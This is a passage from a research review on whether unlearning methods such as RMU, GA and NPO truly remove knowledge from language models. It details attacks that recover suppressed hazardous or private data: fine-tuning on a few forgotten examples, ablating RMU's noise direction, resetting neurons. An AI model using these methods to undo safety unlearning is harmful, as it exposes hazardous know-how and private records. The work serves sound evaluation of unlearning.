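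The new decoders are also linear, since a language model's output layer only computes weighted sums of hidden-state values. So the two studies differ mainly in their questions and in the number of tokens read, not in the complexity of their probes. The scoring may also matter, because a language model graded the WMDP answers from 1 to 4, and an answer can earn partial credit for general biology that RMU was never supposed to remove.

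A failed probe doesn't prove that the data is gone, as RMU's history shows. Another probe may find it. The data may also be spread over several layers, or be missing from the hidden states but still in the weights, as in the toy model with its gate set to 0.

### Probes that succeed without residual information

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original, but they report no decoder results for a model retrained without the forgotten data. Research on image classifiers shows how much that comparison matters. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues made classifiers forget whole classes of images and then trained linear probes on the final hidden layer. Random labelling reduced accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-100 class to zero, yet a probe identified the class with 79.0 per cent accuracy. But a probe on a classifier retrained without that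 class reached 85.2 per cent, more than for any unlearned model, because features learned from other images also distinguish the missing class. When the researchers removed 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, probe accuracy was 30.4 per cent for the retrained model, 57.8 after random labelling and 66.1 for the original, so random labelling had left about 77 per cent of the difference between the retrained and original models.

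The same could happen with language models. A decoder trained on 320 answers about invented authors may learn what such answers usually contain, and general knowledge of biology helps a model answer WMDP questions even if it never saw the hazardous texts. The near-verbatim news text is harder to explain this way, because a model that had never read an article could not continue it word for word for long.

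### Comparing hidden states with CKA

Probes look for particular information. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures how similar two models' hidden states are overall. A researcher gives both models the same N texts and collects the hidden states at one layer in two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. After subtracting the average row from each table, the researcher computes

K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ

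Each entry of K_X is the product of two texts' hidden states, which measures how closely the first model associates those texts. K_Y does the same for the second model. CKA is then

CKA = tr(K_X K_Y) / √( tr(K_X²) × tr(K_Y²) )

where tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way and 0 if the two arrangements have nothing in common. Rotating all the hidden states or multiplying them by a constant makes no difference.

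A small example shows what this number can leave out. Suppose a hidden state has two values. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the text's topic, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on a private yes-or-no fact. Four texts cover all the combinations.

| Change to the hidden states | Can the private fact still be read? | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1 |
| Set the second value to 0 | No | 0.99995 |
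| Set the first value to 0 | Yes | 0.01 |

CKA mostly reflects large differences between texts, and one person's phone number makes only a tiny difference to a model's hidden states. A similarity score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether a particular record survives.

In *PrivUn*, Chen and colleagues used CKA, a similarity score, to compare the hidden states of the original model and each unlearned model at every layer. For NPO, the score stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28, where it fell sharply. Methods that train on substitute answers barely changed most layers. RMU changed the hidden states most, with CKA dropping to 0.83 at layer 20. The researchers conclude that most methods alter only the last layers and leave private information in the middle of the model.

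That conclusion fits the fine-tuning attacks, which recovered over half of the addresses after NPO. The CKA curves alone don't establish it, because *PrivUn* reports no curve for the retrained model, which differs from the original only in its fine-tuning. If the retrained model's hidden states also score 0.98 against the original's, then true forgetting would produce the same score.

RMU's drop at layer 20 is also unsurprising, since the researchers computed RMU's loss at that layer. The drop confirms that RMU changed the hidden states at the intended layer, but doesn't show that those states had contained the private data.

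Similarity between hidden states was also a poor predictor of which records faded together. Chen and colleagues compared each record they had not unlearned with the ones they had. At the last hidden layer, this similarity had a correlation of 0.36 with how much the record faded, about half the 0.73 they found for gradient similarity under GA. At the earliest layer, there was no meaningful correlation.

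### Four regimes of forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) combined such measurements with relearning to find out whether hidden states can predict which unlearned models will recover. They call forgetting catastrophic if accuracy collapses on both the retain set and the forget set, and reversible if a short round of further training restores forget-set accuracy to nearly its original level. These two distinctions give four regimes, of which irreversible and non-catastrophic forgetting is the ideal.

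Their main tests used the model Yi-6B and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Besides CKA, they measured how far the average hidden state had moved. For each layer, they took the two directions in which the original model's hidden states varied most, measured the movement in the plane of those directions, and averaged it over all layers.

A single unlearning request hardly changed the hidden states. GA at the lowest learning rate reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 65.4 per cent, while CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. Xu and colleagues classify single requests as reversible and non-catastrophic, although this one also reduced accuracy on the retain set by 11.5 percentage points.

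They then ran 100 unlearning requests in a row. The table shows the results for GA, followed by relearning on the whole forget set. The original model's accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning (%) | Forget / retain accuracy after relearning (%) | Movement of hidden states after unlearning | Movement after relearning |
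|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 / 14.4 | 80.8 / 65.2 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 133 | 105 |

All three models appeared badly damaged after unlearning, but relearning completely restored only the first two. The third model's hidden states had moved more than ten times as far as the others', so this measurement distinguished it before relearning. After relearning, CKA returned to a high level in the first two models but stayed low in the third.

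How far the hidden states move is a less reliable warning across models and methods, so a developer could not apply one threshold to every model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GA moved the hidden states by 1.79 and reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0.1 per cent, but relearning restored it to 73.2 per cent. NPO at a higher learning rate moved them by only 1.26, yet relearning restored accuracy to only 43.6 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, the hidden states moved by 25.88, but accuracy was 75.2 per cent before any relearning.

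These experiments also measure more than the recovery of private records, because any model with a good command of English and code can predict much of an abstract or a program. After one series of requests had reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero, training on an equal amount of unrelated data raised it to 65.7 per cent. The abstracts may have survived in the weights, or the model may have regained its general ability to predict text. A retrained model's accuracy on the same abstracts would help separate these explanations.

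Xu and colleagues report a possible case of the ideal regime, using a variant of gradient difference that updates only the most influential weights. In one test, it reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and training on unrelated data restored only 3.7 percentage points. But accuracy on the retain set also fell substantially, by 14.1 points. The attacker in these tests had no access to the forget set. In the main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set restored much of the lost performance, so an attacker with some of that data might have succeeded here too.

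RMU mostly behaved like GA. At the two lower learning rates, relearning restored its accuracy on the forget set to 78–80 per cent. At the highest rate, accuracy recovered to only 45.5 per cent on the forget set and 56.8 per cent on the retain set. The forgetting at that rate was therefore somewhat selective, though accuracy on both sets remained well below the original model's.

Tests that leave the weights almost unchanged can miss information that fine-tuning recovers. After 100 GA requests at a learning rate of 0.000006, Xu and colleagues tried rewording the inputs, adding a jailbreak prompt, supplying five examples from the forget set and storing the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy on the forget set above 0.03 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model on the forget set raised it to 78.2 per cent and returned the hidden states almost to where they had been before unlearning.

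## What blocks the answer, and whether RMU forgets more deeply

A decoder can show that an unlearned model still computes a date in its hidden states, but not what keeps the date out of the output. To find the cause, researchers change one part of the model and check whether the answer returns. If a single small change brings back the answers to many questions, the change probably removed something that was blocking them.

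### Late suppression and topic triggers

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity texts. They worked with individual neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number:

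h_new = h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Here a₁ is the first neuron's activation and w₁ is its vector. Unlearning can change how strongly a neuron activates on a text, or the vector it adds.

Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, they tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions, scoring them in two ways. In the usual test, where the model chooses a letter from A to D, some models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The other test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. In that test, 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

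Nobody trained or altered the models for this test, so it can't have taught them the answers. But a model that had never read the forgotten texts would also rank some answers correctly. Sondej and Yang found signs that the correct option in these questions can sometimes be recognised by its length, and selecting questions the original model got right favours those that are easy to guess. Testing a model retrained without the forgotten texts would show how much this matters. Feng and colleagues had seen the opposite pattern after fine-tuning attacks, when models did well at choosing answer letters but not on full answers, so a low score in one format is weak evidence of forgetting.

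The researchers found two mechanisms. In the first, GA, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand fine-tuning) suppress the answer shortly before the output, after it seems to have formed partway through the layers. In these models, some neurons that were already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and up to several hundred times more active with TAR.

A neuron's effect grows in proportion to its activation. Suppose a neuron normally lowers the correct token's score by 0.1 relative to the alternatives. At 50 times the activation, it would lower the score by 5, and the odds of the model choosing that token would be e^4.9, or about 134, times lower than at normal activation. Models rescale the hidden state before the output layer, so the real effect would differ, but a few such neurons could outweigh a correct answer computed in earlier layers. Late suppression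 also fits *PrivUn*'s finding that NPO hardly changed the hidden states before the last few layers.

In the other mechanism, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance inside the model that scrambles its computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful in the usual test work this way.

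The researchers found that two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the hidden states in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. The change was the same for every question, so it could hardly have supplied the individual answers. If these shares refer to the same questions as the count of 14, the K-FADE and CUT models were not among the 14, because before the change the correct answer ranked first on less than half of the questions. The count would then understate how many models still contained suppressed knowledge.

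CUT is also the name Li, Pan and colleagues gave the draft version of RMU. If the public models used that version, the result is early evidence about the RMU family, although the draft did not yet use a random direction.

### Restoring neurons and removing facts

In several models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning moved some suppressed answers back to first place.

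This is weaker evidence than removing a direction, because resetting a neuron copies weights from the original model, and those weights may contain part of the knowledge. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), suggests that they usually contain only a small part. Shone and Dunlap measured how many neurons they had to switch off before a model got a fact wrong. According to 新智元, it took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts, so a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold several complete answers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the model may store a fact in several places. Removing the fact would then take many deletions, but restoring one of those places might be enough to recover it.

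The companion study also suggests what removal looks like. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The model had lost its first choice and gave an answer that fitted the remaining clues. By contrast, most of the unlearned cybersecurity models still preferred the correct answer when the researchers compared full texts.

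Removing a fact this way can damage others. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when a question is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Changing that neuron to remove knowledge of the program may also affect the model's answer about the Gospel. The removal may not last either. As Sondej and Yang note, Lo and colleagues found in 2024 that a model can quickly relearn what it lost with the deleted neurons by reusing other neurons with similar meanings.

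### Neurons that push against the answer

Unlearning can lower an answer's score by weakening whatever supports it or by strengthening whatever opposes it. Suppose three neurons determine the score of the first token of an email address:

| Model | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +4 | +3 | −1 | 6 |
| After weakening the support | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
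| After strengthening the opposition | +4 | +3 | −7 | 0 |

The two unlearned models give the token the same score. But if later training returns neuron 3 to −1, the score in the last row goes back to 6, while the score in the middle row doesn't change.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this difference in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They used the term neuron for any single value in a layer's internal calculations, including those in attention, the part of a layer that draws on other tokens. They estimated the influence of each one on an answer y to a question x as

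influence of neuron i = h_i × ∂P(y | x) / ∂h_i

where h_i is the neuron's value and the derivative is how much a small change in that value would change the answer's probability. A positive result means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it opposes it. They compared the support that disappeared during unlearning with the opposition that appeared.

For most methods, opposition to the answer grew much more than support for it shrank. This was clearest for GA with ordinary retain training, where support fell only in the last layers and the new opposition was mainly in the parts of attention that decide which tokens to draw on. Unlearning seems to have cut the links between a question's key words and the answer without removing the information those words could retrieve.

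The researchers also used the model's vocabulary to read the hidden states at each layer and compared the correct answer with a random wrong one. After GA with retain training, the correct answer ranked above the wrong one in only about 20 per cent of comparisons in layers 18 to 27, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. As with Hu and colleagues' private postcodes, a rate well below chance shows that the model still treats the correct answer differently from wrong ones.

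Every neuron's estimated influence shrinks when the answer becomes less likely, even if the neuron itself hasn't changed, because the derivative of the answer's probability P equals P times the derivative of log P. The lower probability could therefore explain part of the fall in support, but not the growth in opposition, since it makes opposition look smaller too. The measurements are better evidence that new opposition appeared than that any method erased knowledge.

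Yang and colleagues tested whether opposition causes the fragility by adding a penalty to GA with retain training. The penalty discourages neurons from opposing the answer more strongly, and the resulting method is called SSIUU. On TOFU, they unlearned 40 questions about invented authors and then retrained the model on 10 per cent of them. They scored the answers to the other questions by the share of the true answer's words that the model reproduced in order. The attacked model scored 45.4 without the penalty and 31.8 with it. Answers paired at random with the wrong questions score 19.7, so SSIUU roughly halved the recovery above that baseline.

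Before the attack, the models with and without the penalty both scored between 17 and 20, and the SSIUU model had kept slightly more of its other knowledge. The comparison is therefore fair evidence that opposing neurons make an unlearned model easier to attack. A second experiment, on facts about celebrities, showed a larger benefit, but in that experiment the researchers looked at attack results while choosing the penalty's strength.

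The attacks also disturbed some models more than others. The correlation between influences before and after the celebrity attack was 0.73 for the GA model, 0.87 for NPO and 0.99 for SSIUU. Yang and colleagues did not switch off the opposing neurons directly, which would have been a more decisive test.

### The noise in RMU

RMU deliberately disturbs the model's hidden states for forget-set text by training them towards a random vector. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tested how much of the forgetting depends on that vector. They studied a public version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material and answered questions on both with gibberish. Its hidden states for such questions became very different from the original model's, and much larger in norm, at layer 8, immediately after the layer where RMU's loss applies.

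Arditi and Chughtai estimated the direction of the added noise for each topic by comparing the two models' average hidden states. They then prevented the RMU model from adding anything in either direction. Its answers became coherent again, and it regained about 71 per cent of its lost accuracy on the biology questions and about 45 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. For example, if accuracy had fallen from 64 to 30 per cent, a 71 per cent recovery would return it to about 54 per cent.

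Removing the noise from the RMU model did not undo all of the forgetting. In one example, the original model named a genetic mutation, the RMU model produced repeated line breaks, and the repaired model replied fluently that no such mutation was known.

The deeper effect may be a by-product of how RMU creates its noise. The public code changes only the vectors that neurons add, not what activates the neurons. A neuron that responds to virology may have added useful information about it before RMU. Afterward the neuron adds noise, and blocking the noise doesn't restore the information. Arditi and Chughtai suggest this explanation, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

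Knowledge that doesn't return when the noise is gone may still be recoverable in other ways. Feng and colleagues reported an attack that used five retain-set examples to restore about 94 per cent of the biology accuracy an RMU model had lost. Arditi and Chughtai recovered more in biology than in cybersecurity, while Xiao and colleagues, testing held-out facts on a different model, recovered more in cybersecurity. How much RMU seems to have removed therefore depends on the model and on the method of recovery. All these figures come from multiple-choice tests, which can exaggerate what a model has regained.

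One of RMU's developers replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the original paper was mainly concerned with companies that offer fine-tuning. The customer fine-tunes the original model, and the company applies RMU before the customer can use the result, so RMU doesn't need to survive further training. The company can't rely on this once the weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune the model after RMU has been applied.

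### What happens with a different target

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, changed the target in RMU's loss. One of their variants uses

L_forget = E_F[ ‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + c·u)‖² ]

RMU pulls every hidden state towards the same vector, c·u. This variant instead pulls each one towards its original value plus c·u. If training met that target exactly, subtracting c·u would recover the original hidden states and all the information in them.

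Yet the variant lowered WMDP accuracy as effectively as one would expect from RMU. With a random vector, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent, where guessing gives 25, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.4 to 55.9. On Mistral-7B, WMDP accuracy fell from 55.7 to 25.5 per cent. In practice, training doesn't meet its target exactly, so it may have removed some information. But the loss doesn't require the model to remove any, and a score at chance isn't evidence that information was removed.

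The added vector can be one that separates true statements from false ones in the model's hidden states, instead of random noise. With this vector, Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy fell to 28.2 per cent, while its score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions rose from 39.0 to 44.9. A random vector barely changed the misconceptions score.

A random vector is also unlikely to overwrite anything in particular. For a vector chosen at random in d dimensions, *Beyond forgetting* proves that the probability of an overlap of at most ε with any given concept's direction is at least

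1 − 2 exp( −(d − 1)ε² / 2 )

where an overlap of 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. Zephyr-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the overlap is below 0.05 with a probability of at least 98.8 per cent. The random vector makes the hidden state hard for later layers to use, but leaves nearly all of what the state held in any one direction where it was.

### Why the attack studies disagree about RMU

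RMU resisted fine-tuning better than the other methods tested in *PrivUn*, but Deeb and Roger recovered almost all the information it was meant to remove. Yang and colleagues also attacked RMU, on TOFU and on FaithUn, a set of questions about 200 celebrities. Their experiments help explain the disagreement because they used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, the model in *PrivUn*.

| Experiment | Forgotten data | Retained knowledge after RMU | Attack examples | Result of the attack on RMU |
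|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivUn*, Enron | Planted email details | News score 8.4, originally 27.4 | 50 | 18.3% of details, compared with 13.1% for the retrained model |
| Deeb and Roger | Facts from pretraining | At most 5% of accuracy lost | 628 | At least 88% of the attacked original model's accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues, TOFU | Planted author biographies | 93.7, originally 93.5 | 4 or 12 | Score of 88.0 or 91.0, originally 90.4 |
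| Yang and colleagues, FaithUn | Facts from pretraining | 77.8%, originally 89.2% | About 2 to 10 | 52.6% or 75.5% of the questions it had got wrong |

The fact that *PrivUn*'s Enron details were planted doesn't explain its result, because the TOFU biographies were also planted and they came back completely. Deeb and Roger also had a high recovery rate with RMU on their planted birthdays, whereas GA and training on false answers left almost nothing to recover.

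The size of the attack doesn't fully explain the result either. *PrivUn* used far fewer examples than Deeb and Roger, but Yang and colleagues needed only four on TOFU. Those four questions concerned the same two authors as the test, so the model may have learned a name or a book title from them, but it can't have learned to reproduce nearly all the words of 36 other answers.

Stricter scoring may have made a moderate difference between the methods look much larger. *PrivUn* required the model to produce a complete detail, while a multiple-choice answer takes one token. If an address has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with a probability of 0.71, it produces the whole address 18 per cent of the time. At 0.885 per token, it succeeds 54 per cent of the time, which was GA's recovery rate. But RMU still did better than GA under the same scoring, so the format can't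 be the only cause.

The remaining differences are the layer where RMU was applied and the damage to the model. Yang and colleagues applied RMU's loss at layer 7, close to the usual choice, while *PrivUn* applied it at layer 20 of 28. Perhaps a disturbance at the later layer is harder to train away, but nobody seems to have compared the two layers on the same data. *PrivUn*'s RMU model had also lost more than two thirds of its score on the news questions, while the TOFU model had lost nothing.

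Damage alone doesn't always stop an attack, since Deeb and Roger's attack with 628 examples worked even on a model that RMU had badly damaged. Training on that many examples can repair a model as well as uncover its knowledge, but fifty Enron records may have been too few to do both.

### Selective damage

*PrivUn*'s RMU model kept most of its MMLU score, which suggests it avoided general damage, but MMLU is a poor test of damage close to the forgotten subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured that damage separately by comparing each unlearned model with its original on three types of text: the forgotten material, harmless text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia.

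For each type, they calculated how strongly the model's prediction loss responds to each weight. If L is the loss and θ_i is one weight, the sensitivity is the average of the squared gradient:

F_i = average of (∂L / ∂θ_i)²

They then expressed the change in all the sensitivities as a percentage of their original size. An update counts as partially localised if the change is larger for the forgotten material than for its neighbours and small for general text. It counts as globally destructive if the change for general text is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two changes.

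On Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP, RMU was the only one of 12 methods that Ataee and Triantafillou classified as partially localised:

| Text | Change in sensitivity after RMU (%) | Perplexity compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten material | 7.05 ± 0.32 | About 10,000 times higher |
| Harmless text from the same field | 6.04 ± 1.19 | About 100 times higher |
| General text | 0.24 ± 0.17 | Unchanged |

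Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. RMU didn't affect it on general text, so this model hadn't collapsed. But perplexity rose a hundredfold on harmless biology and computing text, which is severe, and sensitivity changed almost as much there as on the forgotten material. The margins of error for the two changes overlap, so the evidence that RMU singled out the forgotten material is weak. Adaptive RMU, which adjusts the length of the target vector, had a slightly larger effect on the neighbouring text than on the material it was meant to remove, and fell into a different class, collateral dominant.

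Something similar could have happened in *PrivUn*, where the model had learned the news articles in the same round of fine-tuning as the Enron records. RMU may have disrupted the model's processing of everything that resembled that training, including the attack's questions. This would explain how a model could do well on MMLU and still be too damaged to give an address.

TRIAGE's measurements don't include a fine-tuning attack. They can show whether a method changed the model selectively, but a selective change can still suppress an answer without removing the underlying information.

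### RMU at equal utility

Yang and colleagues again provide the fairest existing comparison, because they stopped every method at about the same level of forgetting. Scores on TOFU run from 0 to 100. The benign attack trained the models on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the authors in TOFU.

| Method | Retained knowledge | Forget set before the attack | After 4 forgotten questions | After 12 forgotten questions | After general instructions |
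|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 87.5 | 19.5 | 48.7 | 54.2 | 23.4 |
| GA with retain training | 89.4 | 19.3 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 21.0 |
| DPO | 92.3 | 19.6 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 26.6 |
| RMU | 93.7 | 14.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 20.3 |

Before the attack, RMU produced the most forgetting and best preserved the knowledge the model was meant to keep, so by ordinary tests it was the best method in the table. But it was the least resistant to training on forgotten questions. The two versions of GA were more resistant but damaged retained knowledge more. NPO is missing from the table because it collapsed on this dataset.

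On the celebrity questions, the RMU and NPO versions of Llama-3.2-3B retained almost the same amount of other knowledge, 77.8 and 77.6 per cent. After the attacks, the RMU model answered 52.6 or 75.5 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly, depending on the size of the attack, and the NPO model 18.3 or 18.8 per cent. Each model was tested only on three-option questions it no longer got right after unlearning, so guessing afresh would score about 33 per cent, well below RMU's results and above NPO's.

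However, the forget set had only 33 questions, and about 15 to 30 were left for testing after removing the exclusions and the attack examples. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the larger attack recovered about the same share from both methods, 46.7 per cent for RMU and 47.9 for NPO, although RMU had damaged more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. The researchers reported the highest score reached during each attack. They did not attack the original model or a retrained one, so normalised recovery isn't available.

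RMU did better against fine-tuning on general instructions, which left its TOFU score near the level of randomly paired answers. A disturbance that only appears on certain topics would behave this way, because changing it wouldn't lower the training loss on other topics. But this protection isn't reliable, since fine-tuning on five retain-set examples restored most of the biology score in the earlier WMDP experiment.

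Experiments in which RMU preserved the model's utility therefore do not support the advantage it showed in *PrivUn*. When RMU preserves utility, an attacker who has some of the forgotten data can recover at least as much from it as from the other methods. Xu and colleagues' relearning tests on Yi-6B support this, since RMU at moderate strength behaved much like GA. Some of the low recovery in *PrivUn* may still come from genuine removal, but because the model was damaged, it is unclear how much.

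To settle the question, researchers would have to unlearn the same Enron records with GA, NPO, DPO and RMU, applying RMU at both an early and a late layer. They would adjust each method until the models scored equally on the news questions, then attack all of them, along with the original and retrained models, using the same range of training lengths and numbers of records. As a further control, they would apply RMU to unrelated planted data until the model's news score fell to about 8, leaving the Enron records untouched. If an attack with 50 records recovered few addresses from that model too, damage to the model would be enough to explain RMU's apparent resistance.

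## Theory and small models of why fine-tuning reverses unlearning

Fine-tuning attacks often recover records that the attacker never had. A full explanation has to cover how those records survive unlearning and why training on other data makes the model produce them again.

### A direction that the output layer ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that a model's final hidden state can contain information about a secret even when its output contains none. Their theorem covers the model's last step, from the final hidden state R to the next token Z. The model computes the scores for possible next tokens as WR + b, where W and b are the output layer's weights and bias.

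Take a direction v in the hidden state, written as a vector of length 1. Moving the hidden state along v by an amount a adds a × Wv to the scores. If every entry of Wv is the same, all the scores rise equally and the softmax returns the same probabilities as before. The theorem measures how far the output layer is from ignoring v with

ε = min over λ of ( max over tokens i of | (Wv)_i − λ | )

which is zero when the entries are all equal.

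Let S be the secret and C the text the model has read so far. The hidden state's position along v has a part that depends on the secret, μ_S, and random noise with variance τ². The theorem then gives two bounds:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log( 1 + N(μ_S) / τ² )

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ_S)

The first line is a lower bound on the information the hidden state holds about the secret. The second is an upper bound on what the next token reveals about the secret to someone who already knows the text. Var is the variance, and N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ_S is normally distributed. W appears only in ε, so changing W alone can reduce the second bound to zero without reducing the first.

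Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the output layer uses only the first. Then v = (0, 1), Wv is zero for every token, and ε = 0. Let the second number be the sum of a private quantity with variance 1 and noise with variance 0.01, both normally distributed. The hidden state then holds at least ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) = 3.3 bits about the private quantity, or about one decimal digit, while the output reveals nothing about it. If the output layer used the second number slightly, with ε = 0.1, the output could reveal at most 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. An attacker who retrains the output layer to use the second number again regains access to all the information in it.

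The theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent of both the secret and the text. In an ordinary language model, the text determines the hidden state exactly, so there is no such noise. The measure of output leakage, I(S; Z | C), is also an odd fit for private records. A question about Alice's phone number already determines the correct answer, so the measure is zero for every model, including one that recites the number. And if the secret can take only discrete values, such as ten digits, the entropy power is zero and the minimum is uninformative.

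The main point holds without any of these assumptions. If all the entries of Wv are equal, two hidden states that differ only along v produce identical outputs, whatever v encodes.

This proves that such a model can exist, but not that GA or RMU produces one. RMU in its usual form doesn't train W, so it can't make the output layer insensitive to a direction that used to affect its output. GA can change W, but it also changes the earlier layers. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from their layer-by-layer decoders that current methods work mainly by making the output layer insensitive, but they don't report ε for any unlearned model. Shone and Dunlap's overactive neurons suggest a different mechanism, in which the output layer is still sensitive to the answer but something else outweighs it.

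### How training on one record changes another

Write g_A for the gradient of log P(A), the log-probability of the correct answer in record A, and g_B for the same gradient in record B. A fine-tuning step of size η on record A changes the weights θ to

θ_new = θ + η g_A

For a small step, the change in any smooth function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement, so

log P(B) after the step ≈ log P(B) before it + η (g_A · g_B)

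The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is positive when training on either record moves mostly the same weights in the same directions. A gradient ascent step on A has the opposite sign, so it divides B's probability by the same factor. If η (g_A · g_B) is 0.5, one ascent step on A multiplies B's probability by e^−0.5, or 0.61, although the developer never trained on B.

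The approximation gets less accurate as the weights change, because the gradients change with them. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses the same calculation for GA, but only to predict which groups of data will lose or gain and in what order.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on the Enron records left out of unlearning. They measured how much the model forgot each record by the fall in the log-probability of its private tokens, the quantity in the derivation. They compared this with the dot product between the record's gradient and the average gradient of the targeted records.

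| What they compared with forgetting | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, GA | 0.73 |
| Gradient similarity, NPO | 0.55 |
| Hidden-state similarity, last hidden layer | 0.36 |
| Position in the email network | −0.05 |

Measured by squared correlation, gradient similarity accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation in forgetting under GA and 31 per cent under NPO, compared with 13 per cent for hidden-state similarity. The address of one person with unusually close email links to the targeted people became easier to look up, as its probability rose about 42-fold.

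We would expect the lower figure for NPO from its loss, which gives each record's gradient less weight as the model assigns that record a lower probability. NPO's later steps therefore no longer follow the average gradient of the targeted records.

The comparison between gradients and hidden states isn't quite fair, though, because it uses two different measures. The gradient measure is a dot product, which grows with the length of the gradients, and a record with a long gradient changes more under almost any training. For hidden states, Chen and colleagues used cosine similarity, which ignores length. This difference may account for part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.36.

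There is also a mathematical reason for hidden-state similarity to do worse. Counting only the output layer's weights W, and looking at one token in each record, the dot product is exactly

g_A · g_B = (h_A · h_B) × [ (e_A − p_A) · (e_B − p_B) ]

where h_A is the final hidden state for record A, p_A lists the probabilities of all tokens, and e_A is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Hidden-state similarity is one factor. The other is how similar the model's errors are on the two records, and it can be tiny even when the hidden states are almost the same.

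Suppose the original model gives each of two people's correct tokens a probability of 0.9 and the token "sorry" 0.1. The error factor is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After refusal training, "sorry" has a probability of 0.99 for both people and the correct tokens have 0.01, so the factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. If the hidden states haven't changed, a training step on one person's record now affects the other's about a hundred times as strongly as before. Training on one person's address lowers the probability of "sorry" for everyone, which may be why fine-tuning reversed DPO's refusals so easily.

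### From shared forgetting to shared recovery

The dot product is the same in either order, so if unlearning record A also reduces the model's recall of record B, fine-tuning on B should increase its recall of A. This is an inference from the derivation. *PrivUn* measured the correlations during unlearning rather than during the attack, and the unlearned model's gradients may differ from the original's.

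A model with three weights shows how far the effect could go. One weight controls a general readiness to answer with an address, and each of two people has a weight of their own. Let the gradients be

g_A = (2, 1, 0) and g_B = (2, 0, 1)

with the shared weight first. Gradient ascent on A with step size η lowers log P(A) by 5η, since g_A · g_A = 5, and lowers log P(B) by 4η. If the attacker then fine-tunes on B with the same step size, log P(A) rises by 4η. The attacker has undone 80 per cent of the forgetting without having A's record. The other 20 per cent came from A's own weight, which the attack never touches.

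However, overlap alone doesn't recover a secret. Fine-tuning a retrained model on B also makes it more likely to answer with an address, but it raises the probability of wrong addresses for A as much as that of the right one. For the attack to recover the secret, the unlearned model must still contain information that favours the right address, which fine-tuning then allows to affect the output.

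Yoon and colleagues come closest to testing the inference in language models. In their TOFU attacks, the similarly worded questions recovered the most names. These questions also had gradients much closer to those of the forgotten questions than the same-author questions did. Their hidden states were closer too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of gradient similarity from that of hidden-state similarity.

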